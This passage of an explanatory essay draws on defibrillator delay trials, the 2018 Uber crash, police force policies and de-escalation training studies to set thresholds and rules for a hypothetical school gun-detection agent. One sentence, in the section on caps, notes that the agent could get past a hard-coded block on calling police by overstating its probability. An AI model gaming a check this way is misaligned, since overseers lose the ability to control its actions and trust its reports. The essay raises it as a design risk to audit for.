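| Higher rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% | 4.3% |

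Both changes cut inappropriate therapy by at least three-quarters. The results for deaths are less certain, since only 71 patients died in the trial. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports a hazard ratio for death of 0.45 in the higher-rate group, meaning that these patients died at less than half the rate of those with conventional settings. The reduction in deaths in the delayed group fell just short of statistical significance, so the trial is better evidence that waiting avoids needless treatment than that it saves lives.

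Waiting helped partly because the situation often resolved itself. The devices also gave fewer *appropriate* treatments, without any increase in adverse outcomes, and the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that this is because many slower arrhythmias end on their own. This benefit is separate from getting better information, since even a device that classified every rhythm perfectly might have done well to wait. A correct diagnosis doesn't mean the patient needs treatment.

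The American College of Cardiology also raises the possibility that the pacing pulses did harm. Most earlier work had focused on harm from inappropriate shocks, and pacing had looked like the gentler option. If pacing does contribute to deaths, the devices were using their middle response level too freely, and the loss assigned to pacing a patient who needs no treatment should have been higher. But the College calls the results hypothesis-generating, and Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues say in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* that the cause of the lower mortality had not been fully evaluated.

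Later evidence supports the main result. The ADVANCE III trial compared devices that required 18 of 24 intervals between heartbeats to be fast with devices that required 30 of 40. The longer requirement led to fewer inappropriate shocks without making patients more likely to faint. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients* reports that doctors in Japan had generally set devices to treat rhythms from 150–170 beats a minute. After MADIT-RIT, the recommendation for the slower dangerous rhythms was to start at 170 or above, and then to wait 60 seconds or only monitor. Claims about deaths are still cautious. *Temporal trends in the primary prevention of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator selection*, from 2026, describes the reduction in inappropriate therapy as substantial but says only that modern programming "may influence clinical outcomes".

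The trial used a delay of 60 seconds for a heart beating 180 times a minute and 2.5 seconds for one beating 250 times, presumably because a patient with the faster rhythm is likely to lose consciousness sooner. The designers set the longest delay for the rhythms where waiting was safest, and there is no reason to think a 60-second delay at every heart rate would have worked as well.

Heart rate is only a rough guide to how long a patient can wait for a shock from an implanted defibrillator. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that 7 percent of patients receive inappropriate shocks within four years under modern programming, and it proposes asking the patient for confirmation through a phone app. A patient who can answer is conscious, so an answer is evidence that the device can safely wait. If no answer comes, the patient may have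 fainted or left the phone in another room. The proposal is an untested concept, but this is the right kind of check because it is quick and bears directly on whether delay is dangerous.

### A car that waited too long

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car under the control of Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the system recorded:

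| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
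| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough, but each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore lost the key evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

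Sequential testing depends on carrying evidence forward, but this system kept starting over, so it could use only the latest part of more than four seconds of observations. The uncertainty about the category also mattered less than the design implied. A car should avoid hitting a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, so an agent could have decided to slow down without knowing which was ahead. Further observation was useful for predicting her path, but the resets discarded the information needed to do that.

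In Tempe, Uber's system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay braking for one second, which they called "action suppression". The delay applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 70 percent of the acceleration due to gravity, or an unusually abrupt change in braking. During that second, the system could verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the human operator could take over. The car traveled about 60 feet during the delay.

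Uber said it introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The concern was reasonable, since a car that stops suddenly for a plastic bag puts people at risk. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed unnecessary braking.

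The one-second delay was meant to give the operator time to intervene, but the system did not alert her when suppression began. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up only about one second before impact. When the delay ended, the system calculated that even its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision. It was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

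The car could therefore brake hard if that would avoid a crash completely, and otherwise it could only slow down gently. Once it calculated that a collision was unavoidable, it could no longer brake hard to reduce the harm, even though the case for hard braking was strongest then.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. It accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable from a technical perspective in a system still under development. It objected to combining that delay with not braking to reduce a crash's severity, while also switching off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

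Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked automatically 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations it avoided the collision because slowing down gave her time to walk out of the way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse, but it suggests that a simpler system that acted promptly would have done better than a more elaborate one that held back.

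After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression period in stages while testing the effect, and then removed it. It also made the system keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, which is encouraging, but its cars were by then driving no faster than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop, and the software had improved in other ways. The result doesn't establish that the original engineers were wrong to expect false alarms at 45 miles an hour.

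### How long the school can wait

The defibrillators and the car both delayed a strong action to avoid false alarms, and much of the difference in outcome came from how much time was available. A patient with a heart rate of 180 can usually wait a minute, but for the woman in Tempe even a second's delay was too long. Waiting should therefore have its own entries in the loss table, like any other action. The loss from waiting is almost zero if the object is harmless. If the threat is real, the loss is whatever harm the delay allows, which can make waiting the most harmful option available.

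Suppose each second without a response at the school adds 2 units to the loss if there is a gun. When the probability of a gun is 0.94 percent, the agent does better to alert staff before the review if the reviewer will take more than about 30 seconds. If a first reviewer confirms the gun, the probability rises to 31 percent. A second, independent check would then reduce the expected loss by about 15 units, nine times as much as the first, because it could lead the agent either to call armed police or to leave the doors open. But the agent can wait only about 6 seconds for this check before locking the doors becomes the better first step. If staff can reliably lift the lock and doing so adds 3 units to the loss, the limit is about 2 seconds.

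As the probability rises, the second check becomes more valuable, but waiting for its result also risks more harm. The agent should therefore take the milder action immediately and keep looking while it is in force. Police officers use time and distance in a similar way. At 31 percent, the agent should lock the doors, request the second check, and hold back only the call to armed police, since that is the action the result could most usefully change.

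The designer also has to set a time limit for each check and choose what the agent does if no answer arrives by then. Reviewers are sometimes away, and an unanswered request leaves the probability unchanged. At 31 percent, the agent keeps the doors locked and sends someone who can see the entrance. Returning to level 0 would wrongly treat the reviewer's silence as a "no gun" answer.

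## Writing the rule: what police force policies show

Once the school has its thresholds and time limits, the designer has to write them as a rule the agent can follow. One form is a fixed sequence of steps, in which the agent alerts staff, then locks the doors if the danger continues, then calls the police. Another is a matrix that lists the permitted responses for each kind of behavior. A third is a general standard, such as doing what a careful head teacher would think reasonable, which the designer could give in those words to an agent built on a language model. American police departments have decades of experience with all three forms.

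### Ladders, grids and wheels

Terrill, Paoline and Ingram (2011), in *Assessing Police Use of Force Policy and Outcomes*, surveyed a random sample of 1,083 American police agencies about their force continuums and received 662 replies. This was the most common way of matching force to resistance:

| What the person does | What the officer may use |
|---|---|
| Complies | Presence and spoken commands |
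| Refuses or ignores instructions | Light physical contact, such as a firm grip |
| Braces, pulls away or flees | Painful holds, such as pressure points |
| Attacks the officer | Punches, kicks and batons |
| Attacks in a way that could kill | Deadly force |

Over 80 percent of the agencies used a continuum, and 73 percent of those used a linear one, which lists the levels in order. About 10 percent used a matrix and 9 percent a wheel. Small agencies replied much less often than large ones, so the figures describe larger departments better.

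The agencies agreed on using graduated levels of force but not on what belonged at each level. The 476 that described their levels had 123 different orderings, or 59 if levels that repeat the same type of force count as one. Only 20 percent of the agencies that linked force to resistance used the pairing in the table. Agencies especially disagreed about where to place Tasers and similar electric weapons. Nearly 60 percent put them with batons, a quarter with punches and kicks, 13 percent with painful holds and 2 percent with deadly force. There is therefore no standard police ranking of severity for a designer to borrow. Terrill and colleagues found no evidence that any of these arrangements was better than another.

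St. Petersburg, Florida, used a matrix with six levels of resistance and six of force, with check marks showing the most force an officer could use at each level of resistance. Colorado Springs used a wheel, with an officer in the middle and the force options around the edge in no particular order. Deadly force was next to light physical contact, so that officers wouldn't think of force as a series of steps. But the text of the policy still ranked levels of resistance and linked them to suitable types of force.

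Some departments mix the forms. The City of Richmond's *Use of Force Continuum* (2019) has a chart running from an officer's presence to deadly force, next to a list of circumstances that officers should consider, including age, size, disability and how close someone is to a weapon. The list is headed "Totality of the Situation", which echoes the legal standard for police use of force.

### The reasonableness standard

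In November 1984 Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a store in Charlotte, North Carolina, for orange juice. Graham saw a line at the checkout and hurried out. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the friend's car. According to the evidence in the Supreme Court's opinion (reproduced by FindLaw), the officers who came to help handcuffed Graham and refused to let him have orange juice, and one of them insisted that he was only drunk. Connor then learned that nothing had happened at the store, and the officers drove Graham home with a broken foot and other injuries.

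The officers had misclassified a medical emergency as drunkenness, and checking again would have taken almost no effort. Graham's friend had told them Graham was diabetic, and Graham had asked them to look in his wallet for a card confirming it.

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that force during an arrest or stop must be "objectively reasonable" in the circumstances the officers face. Courts must judge the force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight and regardless of the officer's motives. The Court did not decide whether the force against Graham had been excessive, and sent the case back for a lower court to apply the new standard. FLETC's *Part II*, a text from the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers, points out that the ban on hindsight also prevents facts learned later from justifying force. If Connor, the officer, had learned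 the next day that Graham had a violent criminal record, that could not have justified the force.

This is a good way for an auditor to judge an agent's individual decisions. Under the school's loss table, the camera agent is right to lock the doors at a well-founded probability of 31 percent, even if the object turns out to be an umbrella, and wrong to lock them at 1 percent, even if it turns out to be a gun.

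The standard is much less useful as an instruction. The Supreme Court acknowledged that no one can define reasonableness precisely or apply it mechanically, but software has to apply its rules somehow. A language model told to act reasonably would in effect set its own thresholds. Nobody at the school would have chosen them, and they might change with the wording of the instruction.

A standard that works well for judging force afterwards can also fail to prevent harm. *Police Use of Force Policies Across America* (Sutton and Dahir, 2025) describes the death of Roger Fortson, a US airman whom a Florida sheriff's deputy shot in May 2024. Fortson had opened his front door three seconds earlier, holding a legally owned gun at his side. The sheriff's office found the shooting unreasonable and dismissed the deputy, whom prosecutors charged with manslaughter. Fortson did have a gun, but that didn't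 settle whether he was a threat. The school has a similar problem with visiting police officers, who carry real guns, so its rule needs an exception for people whom staff have identified as authorized to carry one.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that courts judging an officer's use of force must also consider the events leading up to it, because those events can make ambiguous behavior look more threatening or more innocent. In 2016 an officer near Houston stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, the officer jumped onto the doorsill and, two seconds later, began shooting. He fired twice and killed Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and ruled for the officer. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the shooting was reasonable.

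An agent should likewise use everything it has observed, which Uber's test car failed to do when it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. The U.S. Supreme Court left open how to treat danger that the officer created, such as by jumping onto a moving car, but an agent's designer has to decide. If the agent locks the doors and pupils start running, they may be running because of the locks, so the agent shouldn't count the running as new evidence of a gun.

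### Eight departments compared

After the survey, Terrill and colleagues examined two years of records from each of eight city departments and asked patrol officers for their opinions of the policy. The table ranks the departments, with 1 meaning the least force, the fewest injuries or complaints, or the most favorable opinion.

| Department | Form | Force for workload | Force for resistance | Citizen injuries | Officer injuries | Officers' opinion | Complaints |
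|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus | Linear | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Charlotte-Mecklenburg | Linear | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Portland | Linear | 7 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 (tie) |
| Albuquerque | Linear | 4 | 6 | 3 | No data | 2 | 2 |
| Colorado Springs | Wheel | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| St. Petersburg | Matrix | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Fort Wayne | Linear | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 (tie) |
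| Knoxville | Linear | 3 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 4 |

No policy did best on every outcome. Columbus officers used the least force relative to the resistance they met, but their department had the second-highest rate of complaints. St. Petersburg had the fewest citizen injuries and complaints, yet its officers gave their policy the lowest rating. Knoxville's officers liked their policy most and suffered the most injuries. Terrill and colleagues declined to endorse or condemn any policy. They left police chiefs to decide which outcomes matter most, which amounts to choosing the weights in a loss table.

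Some of the rankings are easy to misread. Colorado Springs used force least often relative to its workload, but its officers used a Taser or similar weapon in half of the encounters where they used force, compared with 23 percent in Portland, the next highest. A school that counted only how often its agent responded could likewise miss a shift towards severe responses.

Fort Wayne's rank on complaints depends on what they are measured against. It tied for fifth when Terrill and colleagues compared complaints with staffing and workload, but was among the best two when they compared complaints with recorded uses of force. Fort Wayne also used the most force for its workload, which lowers its rate of complaints per use of force. Similarly, an AI agent that called the police constantly could have very few complaints per call.

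Officers' opinions did not reliably predict results. In St. Petersburg, officers most often said their policy made complaints more likely, although the department had the lowest complaint rate of the eight. The school should still ask staff what they think of its rule, since people who dislike a rule may work around it, but it should measure false alarms separately.

Eight departments are too few to show which form of policy works best. Only St. Petersburg had a matrix and only Colorado Springs had a wheel, so nobody can separate the effect of the form from other differences between departments. Columbus and Portland both used linear policies, yet they ranked first and last for force relative to resistance. The comparison also can't show whether a continuum is better than none, because all eight departments had one. The researchers approached two suitable departments without a continuum,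 and both declined to take part.

The data have weaknesses too. Officers reported their own use of force, and when they used several kinds, they may have recorded only the most severe. A ranking also doesn't show how large the gaps are, so first and fourth place could be nearly equal.

### Stricter rules

How strict a policy is may matter more than how it is drawn. *Police Use Of Less Lethal Force* (Terrill and Paoline, 2017) examined 3,340 incidents in three agencies with different policies on non-deadly force. Officers under the most restrictive policy used force less readily than officers under the more permissive ones. With so many incidents, chance is unlikely to explain large differences between the agencies. But there were only three agencies, and they may also have differed in training, supervision or the people their officers met.

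The evidence on shootings is older. Terrill and Paoline report that stricter rules on deadly force have reduced both the number of police shootings and racial disparity in them. In *Less Lethal Force Policy and Police Officer Perceptions* (2013), they had already called the relationship between policy and deadly force well established. *Beyond the final report*, which looks back at the 2011 project, also concludes that policy influences how officers use force, but it isn't independent confirmation.

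A strict rule that reduces force may not improve the overall result, because misses also cause harm. Anyone evaluating the rule has to count that harm, which for police includes injuries to officers and bystanders.

### Fixed steps against judgment

Many people in policing want to abandon the continuum. Mourtgos, Adams and Baty argue that its levels don't correspond to anything real. They examined every incident of non-lethal force at one large city agency in 2018, over 700 in all, and used the suspects' resistance to estimate how far apart the types of force were in practice. Pepper spray ranked below pushing, punching and kicking, contrary to the agency's own order. Physical force, batons and Tasers were very close together. The researchers recommend replacing continuums with the reasonableness standard.

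The results show when officers used each type of force, not how much harm it did. Officers might use batons and Tasers in similar situations even if one caused far worse injuries. The agency's policy also permitted both weapons at the same level of resistance, so some of the overlap is unsurprising. Still, the criticism is a useful warning to anyone who ranks actions by intuition. It applies less to the school's loss table, where the order follows from the estimated losses.

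A second objection is that steps cause hesitation. An officer taught to think of force in steps may try a milder option first when there is no time for it. Police Magazine's *Should Your Agency Resurrect the Use-of-Force Continuum?* urges departments not to bring the diagrams back and argues that "stair-stepping" misreads the case law. Other critics complain that continuums restrict officers more than the law does. Some policies do, but that is hardly a flaw if the department intended it.

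Critics also think resistance is too narrow a basis for the decision. *Re-examining the Use of Force Continuum* (McLean, Alikhan and Alpert, 2023) argues that resistance isn't the only factor behind officers' choices. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) says no continuum teaches officers how to think through a situation. It wants them to ask whether a less injurious option would achieve the same aim, and whether their department and the public would consider the action appropriate. An agent can roughly answer the first question by comparing expected losses. It is better to ask pupils, parents and staff the second question before anyone installs the system.

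Defenders reply that critics misrepresent these policies. Police Chief Magazine's *Taking the Straw Man to the Ground* accuses the critics of promoting a "just be reasonable" standard without "a shred of research". Some linear policies explicitly allow officers to skip steps. Charlotte-Mecklenburg's policy, for example, states that it is "not designed to be a step by step progression". Mourtgos and colleagues do offer research, but it tests whether the levels are distinct, not whether officers do better without them, so the dispute remains unsettled for police.

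Part of this dispute doesn't apply to software. A program can compare four actions in a fraction of a second, so a written rule needn't slow it down. It would be slow only if the designer made it try each level in turn and wait for the result. The case for judgment is strongest in situations the designer didn't foresee, and in those the agent can ask a person.

### Caps, skipped levels and stepping down

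A rule for the camera agent can combine a matrix's ceilings with the school's loss table:

1. Estimate the probability of a gun from everything observed so far.
2. Rule out calling armed police if that probability is below 90 percent.
3. Choose the remaining action with the lowest expected loss, whatever the current level.
4. Repeat this whenever new evidence arrives, and move down as well as up.

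The second step is a cap. Sutton and Dahir reviewed the police policies in force in the 100 largest American cities in 2023 and found that policies had moved towards caps in recent years. Ninety-three percent specifically prohibited shooting at a fleeing person who posed no imminent threat of death or serious injury. Ninety-two percent restricted chokeholds, up from 22 percent in 2015–2016 among the 89 cities with earlier data. Only 27 percent limited drawing a gun to situations where the officer could lawfully use deadly force.

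Sutton and Dahir expect specific limits like these to reduce unnecessary force, but acknowledge that research on the effects is lacking. Their expectation is safer for software, because separate code that the agent can't change can block it from calling the police at 70 percent, whereas an officer can break a rule about drawing a gun. The agent could still get past the block by overstating its probability. An auditor can check the log for calls made below 90 percent much more easily than for calls that were "unreasonable".

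Caps can also limit repetition. Forty-seven percent of the policies limit a Taser to three five-second cycles, and 11 percent require officers to justify every baton strike separately. One alert about a pupil's umbrella does little harm, but an alert every morning for a month would be harassment. The school could allow the agent to send another alert about the same object only if it has evidence beyond what staff have already checked. In Saint Paul, officers must consider another option after three Taser cycles. The agent, however, shouldn't move to a stronger response when it reaches its limit, because two unanswered alerts don't make it more likely that the object is a gun.

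The third step of the school's rule lets the agent skip levels. Fifty-four percent of the police policies make deadly force a last resort, and 79 percent require officers to try de-escalation before using force. It would be dangerous for a programmer to take this language literally, because an agent that had to try every milder option first couldn't call the police immediately, even with a clear view of a rifle. The rule should require the agent to compare the milder options before choosing a severe one, but not to try each of them.

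It isn't clear that starting with a stronger response shortens an encounter. Terrill and colleagues describe one study in which early force seemed to reduce force overall, and another in which it led to more force later. Being allowed to skip levels is therefore not a reason to lower the threshold for any of them.

The rule needs a separate instruction for reducing the response. Only 56 percent of the policies that Sutton and Dahir reviewed require officers to reduce force as resistance falls. An officer may do so without being told, but a program whose only instruction is "lock the doors at 6 percent" will keep the doors locked even after the figure drops below 6 percent.

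The threshold for reopening should be lower than the one for locking, because unlocking can't undo the fright the lockdown has already caused. With the earlier figures, an unnecessary lockdown causes 10 units of harm if it runs its course and 3 if staff lift it promptly. Reopening then avoids 7 units of harm if the object is harmless and gives up 140 units of protection if it is a gun. Once no further check is pending, the agent should tell staff to reopen the doors when the probability of a gun falls below 7/147, or 4.8 percent.

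At 5 percent, the agent would keep locked doors locked but wouldn't lock open ones. This gap also stops the doors from locking and unlocking repeatedly as the estimate fluctuates slightly around 6 percent.

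## Lowering tension before raising the response: the de-escalation trials

The school's thresholds don't account for how the agent's response can affect what the person at the entrance does next. Steele, Lynn and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Law Enforcement Skills* that police officers can unintentionally escalate a situation just by being present. A response's entry in the loss table should therefore be higher if it makes violence more likely and lower if it calms the person.

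De-escalation means using time, distance and communication to reduce the need for a stronger response. Most of the field evidence on whether people can learn it comes from trials of police training.

### A decision tree with a reacting person

The losses in the table's "gun" column are averages over people who fire and people who don't. Suppose one in five people who bring a gun to the entrance would fire it and, for simplicity, that the loss is 0 when they don't. If the loss when they do fire is 300 with the doors locked and 100 with armed police on the way, the averages are the table's 60 and 20.

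Now give the agent two ways to lock the doors. It can sound a siren, which raises the chance that someone with a gun fires from 20 to 50 percent. Or it can lock them quietly while a member of staff talks to the person over an intercom, which lowers the chance to 10 percent. The agent then decides whether to call armed police as well. When the probability of a gun is 31 percent, the expected losses are:

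- **Lock with a siren**
  - then wait: 0.69 × 10 + 0.31 × 0.5 × 300 = 53.4
  - then call armed police: 0.69 × 50 + 0.31 × 0.5 × 100 = 50.0
- **Lock quietly and talk**
  - then wait: 0.69 × 10 + 0.31 × 0.1 × 300 = 16.2
  - then call armed police: 0.69 × 50 + 0.31 × 0.1 × 100 = 37.6

The designer solves a tree like this by starting with the last decision. If the agent has sounded the siren, the better second step is to call the police, with a loss of 50.0. If it has quietly locked the doors, the better second step is to wait, with a loss of 16.2. The agent should therefore start by locking the doors quietly.

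The first step also changes the threshold for the second. If *q* is the chance that someone with a gun fires, calling the police saves 200*q* units when there is a gun and loses 40 when there isn't, so the threshold is 40/(40 + 200*q*). That is 50 percent if locking has no effect on the person, 67 percent after the quiet lock and 29 percent after the siren. The siren increases the danger so much that, under this formula, armed police should be called even for some people who probably have no gun. The school's 90 percent minimum would prevent that call, but it wouldn't remove the danger the siren added.

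A siren has the advantage of warning pupils in the corridors. On these figures, though, a shooting would have to do five times as much harm after a quiet lock as after a siren for the two responses to be equally bad. No school could find the real figures by experiment.

As at a military checkpoint, the person's reaction is also evidence. Suppose staff ask the person to put the object down, and 95 percent of people with harmless objects do so, compared with half of those with guns. If the person keeps holding it, the probability of a gun rises from 31 to 82 percent. But if 30 percent of people with harmless objects don't comply, because they are wearing headphones or don't understand, the probability rises only to 43 percent.

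### Eight studies of police training

Police organizations and researchers disagree about what de-escalation is. Engel and Cherkauskas (2026) list twelve definitions in *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training*. Some refer to tactics, such as keeping a distance and listening, while others refer to the result, a peaceful end to the encounter. Only the tactical definitions are much use for testing, because de-escalation can never fail if the word covers only encounters that end well.

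De-escalation is also hard to judge from police records, because an encounter that officers resolve without force never produces a force report. In Oklahoma City, supervisors reported some form of de-escalation in nearly 90 percent of more than 1,300 incidents in which officers used force, but that doesn't mean de-escalation usually fails.

Engel and Cherkauskas looked for studies that measured what officers did in the field and compared them with a suitable group or period. They found eight, covering six curricula:

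| Place | Training | Comparison | Force | Members of the public injured | Officers injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisville | ICAT | Randomized order | −28% | −26% | −36% |
| Indianapolis | ICAT, shortened | Randomized order | −20% | −25% | No significant change |
| Camden | ICAT | Other departments | −40%, but no effect found for individual officers | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chicago | Situational Decision-making | Randomized officers | −23% | Unclear | −48% in days off |
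| Tempe | PATROL | Randomized officers | No significant change overall | −58% | No significant change |
| Virginia Beach | Basic Skills of Influence | Randomized officers | No significant change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fayetteville and Tucson | Tact, Tactics, and Trust | Randomized officers | No significant change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cincinnati | Local course adapted from ICAT | Not randomized | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

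Only two curricula, ICAT and Situational Decision-making, were followed by less force overall.

### ICAT in three cities

PERF, the police research organization, developed ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics) in 2016 for encounters with people in crisis who are unarmed or have a weapon other than a firearm. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of program evaluations, officers learn to plan before they arrive, take a "tactical pause" if it is safe, and keep a "reactionary gap" (enough distance to respond if the person moves). They also learn to recognize a crisis and listen actively.

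Louisville gave each of 1,049 police officers two days of de-escalation training between February and November 2019. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2020) evaluated the program in *Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training*. They sorted nine patrol divisions into three groups and chose the order of training at random. Every group eventually got the training, and those still waiting served as a comparison. This helps to separate the effect of the training from citywide changes.

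The number of people subjected to force fell by 28 percent, injuries to the public by 26 percent and injuries to officers by 36 percent. About half of the injuries to the public and 60 percent of those to officers needed no medical attention.

The trial randomized the order of only three groups of divisions, so an unrelated change in one group could look like an effect of training. Louisville also revised its policies on force and traffic stops around the same time. The comparison accounts for these changes if they affected all divisions equally, but the new limits on traffic stops may well have mattered more in some divisions than in others.

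Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in Indianapolis and reported it in *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*. Indianapolis trained 1,563 officers in 2022 and 2023, again in three groups of districts in random order. It was short of staff, so it cut the course to eight hours and left out the practice scenarios. About a year after training, the number of people subjected to force had fallen by 19.6 percent and the number injured by 25.2 percent. After 18 months the reductions were 18.3 and 21.8 percent. Officer injuries did not change significantly.

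Arrests also fell by 15.3 percent, and officers who make fewer arrests have fewer occasions to use force. Allowing for this, Engel and colleagues estimate that the training itself reduced force by 5.0 to 19.6 percent and injuries to the public by 11.5 to 25.2 percent. The lower figures may be too low, because if the training led officers to settle more encounters without an arrest, subtracting the fall in arrests removes part of its effect.

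As with the force policies, officers' opinions were a poor guide to results. Their views on force shifted in the intended direction right after the course. Four months later their views had mostly shifted back, but the reduction in force lasted. Fewer than half of the officers said the course had taught them anything new.

Camden, New Jersey, is the hardest of the three to interpret. A 2021 evaluation by Goh found that serious force fell by 40 percent compared with other large departments in the state, but that the training had no significant effect on individual officers' use of serious force. If the course had caused the fall, one would expect officers to use less force after taking it. Officers may have picked up the new habits from trained colleagues, or Camden may have changed in other ways. The Council on Criminal Justice thinks limitations of the study's design may have inflated the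 40 percent figure.

### Considering another reading: the Chicago trial

The Chicago training bears most directly on uncertain classifications, because it taught officers to question their first judgment. Dube, MacArthur and Shah designed and tested it. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (2023), their paper on the training, describes an officer who sees something glint in a shouting man's hand in a dark alley. The officer may decide at once that it is a weapon, although it could be a bottle or a phone. They argue that stress and time pressure lead officers to settle on one interpretation before considering others.

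The course took 16 hours, in four sessions usually weeks apart. Officers practiced noticing and calming their own stress. They then learned to think of more than one explanation for what they were seeing, more than one possible response, and the likely consequences of each. The course also covered "thinking traps", such as assuming the worst, looking only for evidence that supports a first impression, and failing to update that impression when the situation changes.

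In an exercise called the "camera view", officers described a scene using only what a camera could record, such as a man putting his hand in his pocket, and left out interpretations such as disrespect or an intention to shoot. They then discussed other ways to interpret the same facts.

Considering other explanations can also make a situation look more dangerous. In one training video, a young woman paces barefoot in the snow and barely answers an officer's questions. A man comes out, explains that he is looking after her, and takes her back inside. The video drew on a real case in which the woman had been kidnapped. About 60 percent of the simulator scenarios in the course were threatening, so officers weren't simply learning that most suspicions are wrong.

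Dube and colleagues randomly assigned 1,059 of the trial's 2,070 officers to the course, while the rest took other police training. About four months after the course, 1,696 officers from both groups completed a set of laboratory tests.

One test showed officers a driver who jumped out of the car after police stopped it and ran to the rear door. Small details showed that the car was near a hospital. Trained officers gave no more explanations for the driver's behavior than untrained officers did, but 64 percent of them suggested that the driver might need help, compared with 58 percent of untrained officers.

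In another test, officers looked at photographs of ambiguous scenes, such as someone cutting a lock off a bicycle, and chose between a criminal and an innocent explanation. Trained officers remembered more details that counted against the explanation they had chosen, and no fewer that supported it. They were slightly less likely to choose the criminal explanation and decided slightly faster, although Dube and colleagues had expected them to take longer. The differences were small, about a tenth of a standard deviation or less.

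The simulator results are more interesting for classifier designers because the training seems to have made officers better at telling direct threats from other people. In one scenario, an armed homeowner runs out of a house, followed by an armed intruder who opens fire. Only the intruder is a direct threat. Across the scenarios, training added about five percentage points to the gap between how often officers shot at direct threats and how often they shot at other people. Officers did not shoot more at people who posed no direct threat. Moving a threshold could not have produced this result. Some of the gain may have come from the officers' extra practice in the simulator.

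### How certain the Chicago results are

In the four months after the course, untrained officers used non-lethal force 38.1 times per month per 1,000 officers. The rate for trained officers was 8.9 lower, or 23 percent. The standard error was 4.55, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly no reduction to a 47 percent reduction. If the training had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time (*p* = 0.051). The result is promising, but the 23 percent estimate is imprecise.

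The effect may also have been short-lived. The estimated reduction was almost exactly zero in months five to eight and 4.6 incidents per 1,000 officers a month in months nine to twelve. These later estimates are too imprecise to differ significantly from the first one, so the data can't show whether or when the effect faded. Over the whole year, the estimated reduction was 12 percent. There were only 20 incidents of lethal force, too few to detect any effect.

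Trained officers used less force even though a combined measure of their stops, citations, recovered guns and other activity barely changed. Arrests for offenses such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer, which often depend on how the officer interprets someone's behavior, fell by 23 percent. Arrests of Black people fell by 11 percent, with no significant change for others, even though the course didn't focus on race.

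The injury results are weaker than they look. Trained officers took about 0.6 days off a month for injuries on duty, compared with 1.2 for untrained officers. But Dube and colleagues hadn't planned before the trial to use this measure, and it includes any injury at work, such as those from car crashes or forcing open a door. It also counts days rather than injuries, so a few long absences could account for much of the difference. In their *Quarterly Journal of Economics* paper on the trial, Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2025) described trained officers as less likely to be injured, but a count of days off can't establish that.

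Officers recorded 47 percent fewer injuries to members of the public, but the number was very small to begin with, and the drop was not statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes tested. People's own claims of injury did not fall.

### Where force did not fall

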